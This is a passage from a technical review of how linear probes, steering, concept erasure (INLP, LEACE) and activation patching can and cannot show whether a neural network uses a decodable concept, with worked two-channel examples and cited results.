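The difference also appeared in a real recording from 59 electrodes on a man's scalp. The researchers extracted five brain rhythms and tested how well each one's pattern and filter matched the electrical field of a single source in the brain. The correlations were 0.96 to 0.98 for the patterns but only 0.27 to 0.56 for the filters. The sources that best fitted the filters were in the outermost parts of the brain.

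Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, replied that these were special cases with a weak signal and strong noise. They took a recording from electrodes inside the skull of a resting patient and added an artificial signal to some of its 38 usable channels, varying the strength of the signal and the number of channels. They then trained two kinds of linear classifier to detect it. Channels without the signal seldom had one of the ten largest weights, and none did when the signal was strong. Simple tests of one channel at a time also produced some false positives. They conclude that researchers can sometimes trust weights to show where a signal is, though it isn't easy to tell whether they can do so for a real dataset.

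This is a fair correction to the idea that weight maps are always meaningless. But Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda did not vary how the noise was correlated between channels, and correlated noise produces the misleading weights in both two-channel examples. Their result also concerns which channels have the largest weights, while people who interpret probes on language models care about the whole direction. A direction can be far from the pattern without any single weight standing out. The cosine between one classifier's weights and the added signal averaged 0.66 over the simulations, an angle of about 49 degrees.

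### The effect of the penalty

Haufe and colleagues argue that regularisation, the usual penalty on large weights, doesn't make a filter interpretable. For example, even if a penalty sets most weights to zero, the signal may be present in many channels, because a filter may need only a few of them to recover it.

Regularisation does change the direction of the weights. For LDA, a common form of it adds a constant $\lambda$ to each diagonal entry of the covariance matrix:

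$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta.$$

When $\lambda$ is very large, the covariance hardly matters and the filter points along the difference between the class averages. Applied to the example with the useless channel, this gives:

| $\lambda$ | Filter | Angle from the difference of averages | Pattern, from $\Sigma_x w$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 2) | 63° | (1, 0) | 99% |
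| 0.15 | (1, 1) | 45° | (1, −0.05) | 98% |
| 2.85 | (1, 0.1) | 6° | (1, −0.09) | 94% |
| Unlimited | (1, 0) | 0° | (1, −0.09) | 93% |

The filter turns by 63 degrees, while accuracy changes by only six percentage points and the pattern stays almost the same. The pattern is slightly wrong in the lower rows because those filters leave more noise in their output, and $x_2$ is correlated with that noise. The quality of a pattern therefore depends on the quality of its filter, and Haufe and colleagues recommend checking the classifier's accuracy before interpreting its pattern.

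Probes on language models have a further problem: they often have more weights than training examples. The activations of 1,000 statements span at most 1,000 of the 4,096 dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B. We could add any vector orthogonal to these activations to $w$ without changing the probe's output on any training statement. The weights therefore depend on the penalty and the training method as well as the data. According to Sadeghi and Becker, a logistic probe on separable classes tends towards the boundary with the widest margin as the penalty vanishes, and that boundary's weight vector need not point in the LDA direction.

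### The difference of means

If the pattern is the difference between the class averages, a researcher can find it without training a probe by subtracting one average from the other, as Noël and Lu did. Researchers call this method difference of means. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* builds its directions from averages because the weights of its probes did not point along the difference between the classes.

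The difference of means is usually worse at detecting the concept. Sadeghi and Becker compared directions with different values of $\lambda$ on three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, for truthfulness and for positive or negative sentiment. The best direction for detection had a $\lambda$ close to the average variance within the classes and an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 on held-out examples, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. Correlated noise is therefore substantial in these models, and a good probe has to cancel much of it. When Sadeghi and Becker added the directions to activations to change the models' output, the most effective directions were closer to the difference of means.

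*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) also found that accuracy differed between methods when probing Llama-3.1-8B for the outcome of conflicts between instructions. Balanced accuracy was 0.81 for the difference of means, 0.92 for logistic regression and 0.97 for a version of the difference of means that adjusts for covariance. All three methods separated the two outcomes, but with different directions. The comparison used each method's best layer (14, 20 and 26 respectively), so the directions may differ partly because the layers differ.

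A difference of means can also mislead because it includes everything that differs on average between the two sets of examples, including confounds. Noël's directions for evaluation awareness, for example, changed greatly with the wording of the prompts. Haufe and colleagues describe a related problem in brain recordings, where an artefact much larger than the signal can dominate the pattern even if it correlates only slightly with the label. The theorem turns a filter into a description of how the activations vary with the probe's output, but that description doesn't show whether the labels captured the intended concept.

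### Can the angle between two probes be meaningful?

Some researchers use probe weights to study how a model's concepts relate to each other. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained six probes on OLMo-2 1B, a small open model. Each probe separated sentences about one moral concern, such as care, fairness or loyalty, from matched neutral sentences. At a middle layer, the average cosine between the six weight vectors was 0.26. Six probes for unrelated concepts such as tense and topic, built the same way, averaged 0.013. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model distinguishes the moral concerns but represents something they share.

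Angles between filters are difficult to interpret because they also depend on noise. To see this, return to the example with the useless channel and suppose that a second concept changes only $x_2$, with the same covariance within its classes. Its pattern is $(0, 1)$, at right angles to the pattern of the first concept. But its filter is

$$\Sigma^{-1}\begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} \propto \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 3.4 \end{pmatrix},$$

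and the cosine between this and the first filter, $(1, 2)$, is 0.98. Two concepts that change the activations in completely different ways therefore have almost parallel probes, because both probes have to cancel the same noise.

In one of two checks, Reblitz-Richardson retrained the probes on random resamples of the 32 training pairs for each concern. In most of the later layers, the new weight vectors had an average cosine similarity above 0.8 with the original ones. The directions are therefore fairly reproducible, but the misleading weights in the simulations by Haufe and colleagues were also fairly reproducible.

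The other check, repeating the analysis with differences of means, is more informative. The cosine between each probe's weights and the corresponding difference of means was 0.67 to 0.72, an angle of roughly 45 degrees. With differences of means, the moral directions still had a positive average cosine with each other, but at the first layer it was 0.41, compared with 0.22 for the probes' weights. So the finding that the moral concerns share a component doesn't depend on using the probes' weights, but the apparent size of that component does.

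### The read vector

A filter and a pattern both describe activations, but not what the rest of the network does with them. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, give the example of a model that screens job applications and may encode the applicant's gender without basing its score on it. To find out whether the score depends on gender, they look at how the part of the network after a chosen layer responds when the encoding of gender changes.

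For small changes, a third vector describes this response. Let $m(h)$ be a number that summarises the output for an activation $h$, such as the model's score for answering "True" minus its score for answering "False". If we add a small vector $\delta$ to the activation, then

$$m(h + \delta) \approx m(h) + g \cdot \delta,$$

where $g$ is the gradient of $m$ at $h$. We can call $g$ the read vector, since it gives the direction to which the output is most sensitive. When the concept changes by an amount $t$, the activation moves by $t\,a$ along the pattern, and the output changes by about $t\,(g \cdot a)$. To a first approximation, whether the network uses the concept at this place therefore depends on the product $g \cdot a$.

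The probe's training data consist of activations and labels, so they contain no information about $g$. Suppose that four networks produce exactly the activations in the example with the useless channel but have different later layers. The same probe, with the filter $(1, 2)$ and an accuracy of 99 per cent, works on all of them. The table shows how much the output changes when the activation moves along the pattern or along the filter:

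| Read vector | Change along the pattern (1, 0) | Change along the filter (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 2) | 1 | 5 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 2 |
| (2, −1) | 2 | 0 |

The network with the read vector $(0, 1)$ does not use the concept, but moving its activations along the probe's weights would change its output. The network with the read vector $(2, -1)$ does use the concept, but moving its activations along the probe's weights would not change its output. Real networks are nonlinear, so $g$ changes from one input to the next and the approximation fails for large changes.

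Weichwald and Grosse-Wentrup (2017), in *The right tool for the right question*, show that filters and patterns can mislead researchers about causes even when the label is the behaviour itself. They describe a hypothetical brain with four measured regions and work out what a researcher with unlimited data would find. A hidden process drives a target region and a compensation region. The target region excites a motor region, the compensation region inhibits it, and the motor region determines how well the person performs. A disturbance region receives signals from the compensation and motor regions but doesn't affect performance.

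| Region | True effect on performance | Forward model (pattern) | Backward model (filter) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 1 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Compensation | −1 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Motor | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Disturbance | 0 | −2.4 | 0 |

The disturbance region has by far the largest entry in the pattern, although it has no effect on performance. The target region improves performance, yet its entry is negative because the hidden process that activates it has an even stronger effect on the compensation region. The filter has a nonzero weight only on the motor region, since the other regions add nothing to the prediction once the motor region's activity is known. If the researcher had not recorded the motor region, the filter would have given the target and compensation regions equal positive weights, although their effects are opposite.

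In a companion example, Weichwald and Grosse-Wentrup use a stimulus as the label, and the forward model recovers how the stimulus affects each region. We can therefore use a pattern to learn how an input changes the activations, provided that nothing else varies with the label. To learn how activations affect behaviour, we need to model behaviour as a function of the activations. Haufe and colleagues say the same about experiments that control brain activity and measure what the person or animal does.

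### Splitting a truth probe into features

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared a probe's direction with the output's sensitivity in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large collection:

$$h \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i.$$

Each $d_i$ is a fixed direction, called a feature, and $f_i$ is how active it is on a given input. Most of the $f_i$ are zero for any one input. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to something recognisable. The autoencoder in this study had 16,384 features and reproduced the activations well but not perfectly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.89.

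Tiwari and colleagues gave the model true and false statements and instructed it to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly. The probe separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. Removing the probe's whole direction from the activations changed 18.1 per cent of answers, so they already knew that the direction affected the output. They wanted to find out which features were responsible. The probe comes from a regression that predicts activations from labels, so its direction is closer to a pattern than to a filter.

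They had decided against a logistic probe because its most important features depended too much on the penalty. Its training accuracy stayed between 98 and 100 per cent at every penalty strength they tried. But as they strengthened the penalty, the number of features it shared with the unpenalised probe, among the 30 with the largest weights in each, fell from 23 to 18 and then to 4.

Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features by $|w \cdot d_i|$, which measures how well a feature lines up with the probe, and separately by the average size of the gradient of $m$ with respect to $f_i$. That gradient is $g \cdot d_i$, the read vector measured along the feature. The top 100 features in the two rankings shared 12 features, and the overlap was 11 to 14 per cent for the other list lengths they report. By chance, the two top 100s would have shared fewer than one feature, so the probe and the output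 were related, but only weakly.

They then removed groups of features from the activations. Removing features that were high in both rankings changed 13 per cent of answers with 16 features and 27 per cent with 54. Removing features that were high only in the probe's ranking changed 6 per cent, and removing random features changed 1 per cent. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time. When they chose the features on half of the data and tested them on the other half, removing the shared features changed 12.2 per cent of answers and removing the probe-only features changed 8.5 per cent, a smaller gap than before.

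A further comparison used 16 features in every group:

| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Contribute most to the probe's score | 17.6% | 39.9% |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 4.9% |
| Best aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 16.4% |
| Output most sensitive to them | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.2% |

The features to which the output was most sensitive did no better than the ones best aligned with the probe. This is less surprising given that removing a feature changes the output by roughly $-f_i\,(g \cdot d_i)$, which depends on both the feature's activation, $f_i$, and the output's sensitivity to it, $g \cdot d_i$. The gradient ranking ignores how active each feature is.

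Tiwari and colleagues found the most effective group in the table without using any information about the output. They selected features by combining each one's alignment with the probe and how active it was. This group had almost as much effect as removing the whole direction, so they limit their negative conclusion to the weights alone. The theorem about filters and patterns also requires combining the weights with data about how the activations vary. But this selection method probably worked so well because the direction affected the output, as was already known. The method would find the features behind a probe's score just as easily if none of them affected the output.

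It is also unclear what the model lost when Tiwari and colleagues removed the shared features. In a test on 800 statements, this changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False". The researchers explain that the features supply positive evidence for "True". The result would look much the same if the features made the model favor "True" whatever the statement, so it is weaker evidence that the model uses an assessment of each statement.

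In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) traced which features in Gemma-2-2B raised a toxicity probe's score and which raised the probability of the next token. They found a sharper separation between the two sets. Removing the features that mattered only for the probe cut its average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Removing those that mattered only for the next token always changed that token but left the probe's score at 101.8. The separation was weaker for truthfulness, where removing the features that mattered only for the probe changed the next token in 25 per cent of cases.

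Part of this contrast comes from how they chose the features, since each group excludes features that matter for both. Removing those shared features changed the next token in 38 per cent of cases for toxicity and 67 per cent for truthfulness. Many next tokens also have little to do with toxicity. After a report that quotes an insult, for example, the model might continue with "removed", a choice that may depend mostly on grammar and the rest of the sentence. If the prompt had asked whether the quotation was offensive, the same features might have mattered much more.

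## How can one test whether a network uses a decodable concept?

A probe's accuracy can't show whether a network uses a concept, partly because the probed activations and the output may have a common cause. Suppose a probe at one layer of a language model predicts which requests the model refuses. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*, a paper on causal claims about language models, that an earlier layer might encode some other concept that affects both the refusals and the activations at the probed layer. The probe would then be just as accurate even if the refusals did not depend on the probed activations.

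Editing the prompt doesn't show whether the network uses a decodable concept either. If replacing "France" with "Japan" changes the model's answer from "yes" to "no", the model as a whole is sensitive to the edit. But the edit changes activations at every layer, so we can't tell which of them affected the answer.

Researchers therefore alter the activation at one place, such as layer 12 of 32, and let the later layers run as usual. They can add a vector to it (steering), remove the information that a linear probe would need (erasure), or replace it with an activation from another input (activation patching).

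### Steering

To steer a model, a researcher chooses a direction $v$ and a strength $\alpha$, replaces the activation $h$ with

$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

and compares the output with that of an unaltered run. It helps to try several strengths and both signs, since pushing a concept in opposite directions should usually move the output in opposite directions.

The choice of steering direction can determine the result. In the two-channel example, steering along the pattern, $(1, 0)$, correctly shows that the network that outputs $x_2$ ignores the concept and that the one that outputs $2x_1 - x_2$ uses it. Steering along the probe's filter, $(1, 2)$, gives the wrong result for both networks.

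The size of the change matters too. The two class averages are 3 apart on $x_1$, so adding $(3, 0)$ turns a typical negative example into a typical positive one. To raise the probe's score by the same amount along the filter, we would add $(0.6, 1.2)$. This moves $x_2$, which has the same average in both classes, by about three of its standard deviations, so the network would almost never produce the resulting activation by itself. Some experiments make far larger changes. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) mentions work that multiplied feature values by up to 15.

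### Erasure by repeated projection

If a network uses a concept, erasing the concept from its activations should harm its performance on tasks that require it. *Null It Out* (2020) describes a method called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). The researcher trains a linear probe with weights $w$ and then removes the part of every activation that lies along $w$:

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\,w.$$

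That probe now gives every activation the same score. But several directions may each partly predict the concept, so a new probe can often still do better than chance. The researcher therefore trains another probe on the altered activations, projects again, and repeats this until new probes do no better than chance.

One projection that removes the component along the filter $(1, 2)$ turns $(x_1, x_2)$ into $(0.8x_1 - 0.4x_2,\; 0.2x_2 - 0.4x_1)$. The network that outputs $x_2$ now outputs $0.2x_2 - 0.4x_1$, which averages $-0.6$ in one class and $0.6$ in the other, so the projection has put the concept into an output that lacked it. The network that outputs $2x_1 - x_2$ gives the same output as before, so it would seem not to use the concept. A new probe would still classify about 90 per cent of the altered examples correctly, and a second projection would remove the only dimension left.

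Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, show that INLP can make the same kind of mistake on real text. They illustrate it with a classifier that predicts people's profession from two features, one for profession and one for gender, and gives no weight to the gender feature. Gender and profession are correlated in the data. They prove that a gender probe can then give some weight to the profession feature, even if the gender feature alone would allow perfect accuracy, because this widens the margin between the probe's boundary and the nearest examples. Projecting out the probe's direction therefore mixes the two features. Afterwards, the classifier can assign different professions to two people who have the same profession but different genders.

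In one experiment, the researchers trained a classifier to detect number words such as "fifteen". All the training sentences had the same length label, so the classifier had no reason to use length. The researchers then used INLP to erase sentence length, running it on data in which the number-word and length labels agreed 80 per cent of the time. By the time task accuracy began to drop, changing a sentence's length changed the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points. With further rounds, accuracy fell to chance, 50 per cent.

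In amnesic probing, researchers erase a concept with INLP and treat such a drop as evidence that the network uses the concept, which here would have been a false positive. Kumar, Tan and Sharma recommend first trying any erasure method on a classifier that is known not to use the concept. On MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs that may contradict each other, erasing information about whether words like "never" were present reduced a classifier to guessing at every level of correlation between those words and the label except zero. Balancing the data to remove the correlation can therefore help, if the researcher knows which features to balance.

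### Least-squares erasure

Correlated noise slants the filter in the two-channel example, and a later method, *LEACE* (2023), corrects for this. It is based on a theorem that a linear predictor can do no better than a constant guess, on any convex loss such as the one used in logistic regression, exactly when the average activation is the same in every class. Equal averages are sufficient because, for a convex loss, a linear predictor's average loss is at least what it would be if we replaced each activation with its class average. If those averages are equal, the replacement makes every input identical, so the predictor can only make a constant guess.

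Many alterations would make the averages equal. Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) is the linear one, allowing for a constant shift, that changes the activations least in terms of squared distance. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally and independently in every direction, projects out whatever correlates with the label, and then reverses the rescaling. For a concept with two values and centred activations, the whole procedure reduces to

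$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot a}\,a,$$

where $w$ is the LDA filter and $a$ the pattern. LEACE measures the concept with the filter but subtracts it along the pattern, while INLP uses the filter for both.

In the example this turns $(x_1, x_2)$ into $(-2x_2, x_2)$. The table compares the two methods:

| Network | Normal output | After projecting out the filter | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
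| Ignores the concept | $x_2$ | $0.2x_2 - 0.4x_1$ | $x_2$ |
| Uses the concept | $2x_1 - x_2$ | $2x_1 - x_2$ | $-5x_2$ |

LEACE gives the right result in both rows. It changes a linear output with read vector $g$ by $-(w \cdot h)(g \cdot a)/(w \cdot a)$, which is zero whenever the output doesn't depend on the pattern.

LEACE also removes far fewer dimensions than INLP. In the *LEACE* paper's comparison on parts of speech in BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 and still left the concept decodable.

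LEACE doesn't solve the problem of confounds. If gender and profession are correlated in the data, the average activations of men and women also differ in the profession feature, and LEACE removes that difference too. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes a variant, SPLINCE, that preserves the covariance between the activations and the main task's label. The same paper points out that a linear score can still help rank examples by class even when its average is the same in both classes. For example, if a score is always 0 in one class, and in the other is 1 three-quarters of the time and −3 otherwise, both averages are 0 but the AUROC is 0.75. Later layers are nonlinear, so they might also recover a concept that no linear probe can.

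### Activation patching

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains patching with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and stores the activation at a chosen place. The researcher then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt and replaces the activation at the same place with the stored one. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the copied activation contains something that matters for recalling the location.

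The two inputs should differ only in the concept being tested, so that the result can be connected to that concept. Makelov and colleagues use pairs that differ only in the order of two names, such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" and the same text beginning "Then, John and Mary". The right completion is "Mary" for both.

This is harder for truth, since "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is in Japan" differ in country as well as in truth. One check would be to copy the activation from the Japan statement into a run on "The city of Paris is in Peru". Both statements are false, so the model should still answer "no".

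Researchers can also patch along a single direction. If $v$ has length 1, and $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the activations for the two inputs, the patched activation is

$$h_B' = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v.$$

Patching along $v$ is steering with a strength set by the other input. The researcher may take $v$ from a probe or find it with distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts $v$ by gradient descent until patching along it produces the desired output.

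### Controls

Almost any alteration can make a network perform worse, so a change in the output needs a comparison. The usual control for erasure removes the same number of randomly chosen dimensions, and for steering it adds a random vector of the same length. *LEACE* used such a control when erasing parts of speech at every layer of the language model LLaMA 7B. The erasures had to be fitted one layer at a time, because each one changes the activations that reach the next layer. These are the model's prediction losses, in bits per byte of text:

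| Alteration | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.69 |
| Random dimensions | 0.69 |
| LEACE | 1.73 |
| SAL, an older method that ignores correlations between features | 3.24 |

The random control makes it unlikely that an arbitrary removal of this size would have the same effect as LEACE. But SAL left the model worse than a predictor that uses only each token's frequency, which would have scored 2.90. A researcher who used only SAL would have overestimated how much the model depends on parts of speech.

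Random dimensions can be too weak a control. Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023) found in *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* that removing a few random dimensions from large activations consistently made no difference. When they kept only a few random dimensions, the results varied so much that a single random draw could mislead. It is better to use many random draws, and to compare the concept with an unrelated one that accounts for about as much of the variation in the activations.

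A control can also repeat the intervention at another place in the network. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), a study of how models state their confidence in an answer, did this with Gemma 3. Patching one token position at layer 25 restored 24.3 per cent of the model's original confidence, but patching the next position restored none (−1.4 per cent). Before patching, the activations at both positions were almost identical to those in a normal run, with a cosine similarity of 0.999. The study also got consistent results from five kinds of intervention, which makes it less likely that a fault in one of them explains the effect.

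Researchers should also check that the model still writes coherent text and does well on tasks that don't require the concept. If a model answers "no" to everything after researchers change its encoding of truth, a test with only true statements would look like a success.

### Completeness and intervention selectivity

An ideal alteration changes the encoding of one concept completely and leaves everything else alone. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) call these two requirements completeness and selectivity, and in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* they measured how closely existing methods meet them. We can call the second requirement intervention selectivity to distinguish it from Hewitt and Liang's unrelated selectivity measure for probes.

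They asked BERT to fill in the verb in sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door". They tried to alter BERT's representation of whether the subject ("boy") is singular or plural, without altering its representation of the number of the noun just before the gap ("keys"). To check each alteration, they trained separate validation probes on data that the intervention methods had not used and that was sampled to make the two concepts independent.

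If an alteration should make the subject plural, its completeness is the probability that the validation probe then gives to "plural". If it should erase the concept, a probability $p$ of 0.5 counts as perfect, and completeness is $1 - 2|p - 0.5|$. Intervention selectivity is 1 minus the change in the probe's probabilities for the other noun, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two:

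$$R = \frac{2CS}{C + S}.$$

An alteration that does nothing would be perfectly selective, but it would score badly on reliability because it is incomplete.

These are the scores in BERT's last layer, with each method at its most reliable strength:

| Method | Type | Completeness | Intervention selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear, switches the value | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
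| FGSM | Nonlinear, switches the value | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Nonlinear, switches the value | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Nonlinear, switches the value | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Linear, erases the concept | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear, erases the concept | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP but moves each activation to the other side of their decision boundaries. The nonlinear methods train a probe with a hidden layer and change the activation along the probe's gradient until the probe predicts the other value of the concept. RLACE searches for a small set of dimensions whose removal prevents linear probes from predicting the concept.

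With every method, making an alteration stronger eventually disturbed the other concept more, so reliability levelled off or fell. The nonlinear methods were most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12. Canby and colleagues suggest that BERT may encode these concepts less linearly in its earlier layers. If so, evidence for linear encoding near the output may not apply to those layers. More reliable alterations generally had a larger effect on BERT's choice of verb.

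The scores for erasure are low partly because of how successful erasure is defined. As Canby and colleagues say, no English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural, so there is no natural example of a successfully erased activation. A validation probe might still classify an activation confidently after the concept has been erased from it.

High completeness isn't a guarantee either, because it is measured with a probe. In the two-channel example, a validation probe would also learn the filter $(1, 2)$. Adding $(0.6, 1.2)$ would change the probe's prediction as much as a real change of class would, but leave the network's output $2x_1 - x_2$ unchanged. A researcher who trusted the probe would wrongly conclude that this network doesn't use the concept. The measured selectivity is also limited, because it covers only one other concept and an activation encodes many.

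### The subspace illusion

Patching along a direction can produce the expected output even though the network doesn't normally use that direction. Makelov and colleagues show this with a tiny network that copies its input $x$ to its output. It computes three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second plus the third, so the output normally comes entirely from the third. They call the first value disconnected because it varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and the second dormant because it would affect the output but is always 0.

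An input of 1 gives hidden values $(1, 0, 1)$, and an input of 5 gives $(5, 0, 5)$. If we patch the first set with the second along the direction halfway between the first two values, the result is $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as for an input of 5. The difference in the disconnected value has activated the dormant one, and the third value hasn't changed. But the matching output makes it look as if we had found where the network stores its input.

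The filter $(1, 2)$ has the same flaw when the network outputs $x_2$. The concept changes only $x_1$, so it doesn't affect the output. If two activations differ by $(3, 0)$, patching along the filter adds $(0.6, 1.2)$ and changes the output by 1.2, although copying the whole activation would leave the output unchanged.

Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2 Small, using the sentences about Mary and John. Earlier work had found that the MLP in the eighth layer contributes little to this task, but DAS still found a direction in it that seemed to encode the order of the names. The table shows how much patching reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction of more than 100 per cent means that the preference reversed on average. They repeated the test on the residual stream, through which all information at that token position must pass.

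| What they patched | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that the MLP's output weights cancel, and copying the whole activation slightly strengthened the right answer. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks, and it had a cosine of 0.78 with the direction to which the relevant attention heads were most sensitive. The MLP result was also suspect because DAS could find an even more effective direction after the researchers had replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers.

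Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions under this definition, and that the cases found in practice result from how the directions were trained and evaluated. The definition depends on the choice of coordinates. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the hidden values in their tiny network would make the illusory direction the faithful one. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix the MLP with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the model. The two checks are useful whether or not "illusion" is the right word, because a direction that has an effect only when separated from the rest of the activation is poor evidence about the network's normal computation.

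### Activations the network never produces

Even adding a difference of means to an activation can produce one that the network never produces by itself. Grant and colleagues give an example with four numbers per activation. In class A, the activations are $(1, 0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 1, 0)$. In class B, they are $(0, 0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 1, 1)$. The difference between the averages is $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$, and adding it to $(0, 0, 1, 0)$ gives $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$. One unit in the next layer computes $h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4$ and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. It outputs 0 for all four natural activations but 0.5 for the altered one, and this alone makes the network answer "A". The output changes as the researcher expected, but through a unit that plays no part in recognising class A.

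Grant and colleagues found that difference-of-means patching, distributed alignment search (DAS) and reconstruction by sparse autoencoders all shifted activations away from their natural distribution. Such shifts are harmless if they lie in directions that don't affect the later layers. The researchers recommend reporting the size of the shift and testing each intervention in several contexts.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether such shifts can reveal misleading successes. They added hidden pathways to four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. These pathways were inactive on all the test prompts but could affect the answer if an alteration pushed the model's activity out of its usual range. They then switched the pathways off to find which alterations had succeeded only because of them. On a task where the model chooses between "he" and "she",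 two common measures of distance from natural activations did worse than chance at identifying these cases, because the misleading successes tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. With the three most visible kinds of pathway, 81 to 100 per cent of DAS's successes on this task depended mostly on the pathway.

Liu and Chen found little sign of the problem in unmodified models. They forced each later neuron to stay within its normal range and measured how much of the alteration's effect disappeared. By this test, at most 0.8 per cent of successful standard alterations relied on unusual activity. When they barred DAS from the most important directions in Qwen2.5-7B, however, about 30 per cent of its successes on a grammar task did. The test also misses most cases in which each neuron stays within its normal range but the combination is unusual. On models with hidden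 pathways, it caught at most 2.6 per cent of these misleading successes, compared with at least 80 per cent of those in which single neurons left their normal range.

### Redundancy and compensation

An alteration may also have no effect even though the network uses the concept, because the network might have another copy of it. If an activation contains two copies and the output needs only one, erasing either copy alone changes nothing. Later layers can also compensate for the alteration. Makelov and colleagues cite McGrath and colleagues, who found that when researchers remove or overwrite a component's output, normally inactive backup components can take over. A researcher can look for this by holding the later components at their normal values, or by altering several places at once.

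Rozanova and colleagues studied models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. In their dataset, the right answer depends only on how two phrases, such as "poodle" and "dog", are related and on whether the context reverses the inference. "I bought a dog" follows from "I bought a poodle", but "I didn't buy a dog" doesn't follow from "I didn't buy a poodle". They used INLP to erase features from the activation that enters the final classifier. In one model, which had an accuracy of 79.8 per cent, erasing both features changed accuracy by only 0.3 points, and erasing the right answer itself lowered it by only 1.6 points. Across their five models, the largest drop from erasing the right answer was 16.5 points.

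They suggest that INLP removed too little from activations with many redundant dimensions. That can't be the whole explanation if the final classifier is linear, as they say it is, because a linear classifier could not have recovered the answer if no linear rule could. The new probes probably missed some linearly decodable information that survived. In either case, the experiment is a good reason not to conclude from a failed erasure that a network ignores a concept.

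The opposite procedure was more informative. When Rozanova and colleagues kept only the directions the probes had found, accuracy rose steeply as they added directions for the right answer or for the relation between the phrases. Accuracy didn't rise much faster when they added directions for the context than when they added random directions.

### Which claims does the evidence support?

Joshi and colleagues sort claims with a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which separates associations, the effects of interventions, and counterfactual claims about what would have happened in a particular case. Applied to refusals, their analysis of common methods looks like this:

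| Evidence | Supported claim | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| A probe predicts refusals | Refusal is decodable at this layer | Whether the layer computes refusal |
| Steering changes refusals | Adding this vector changes refusals on the tested prompts | Whether the vector stands for one concept that the model normally uses |
| Patching a component changes refusals | Changing this component is enough to change refusals | Whether the component is necessary, or the only one |

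In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, the researchers judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. The count depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes". The researchers treated it as a possible causal claim, but some papers may use it to mean only that a probe succeeded.

A successful patch can show that a component is sufficient to produce refusals, but not that it is necessary, because other components might produce the same refusals. This difference matters most when a claim refers to "the refusal mechanism", since "the" implies that there is only one. But a network can still use a concept at a given place even if it has a backup elsewhere.

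Joshi and colleagues argue that counterfactual claims about single prompts are largely unverifiable without further assumptions about the model's structure. This seems too strict in one respect for neural networks, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation altered. However, the result shows the effect of that alteration, which may not be the effect of changing the concept.

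## What have experiments found when they compared decodability with use?

Altering some decodable concepts in a network's activations changes its output, while altering others doesn't, even when a probe decodes them with close to 100 per cent accuracy. Although training rewards a language model only for its predictions, an activation can contain information that the network does not use at that point, for several reasons.

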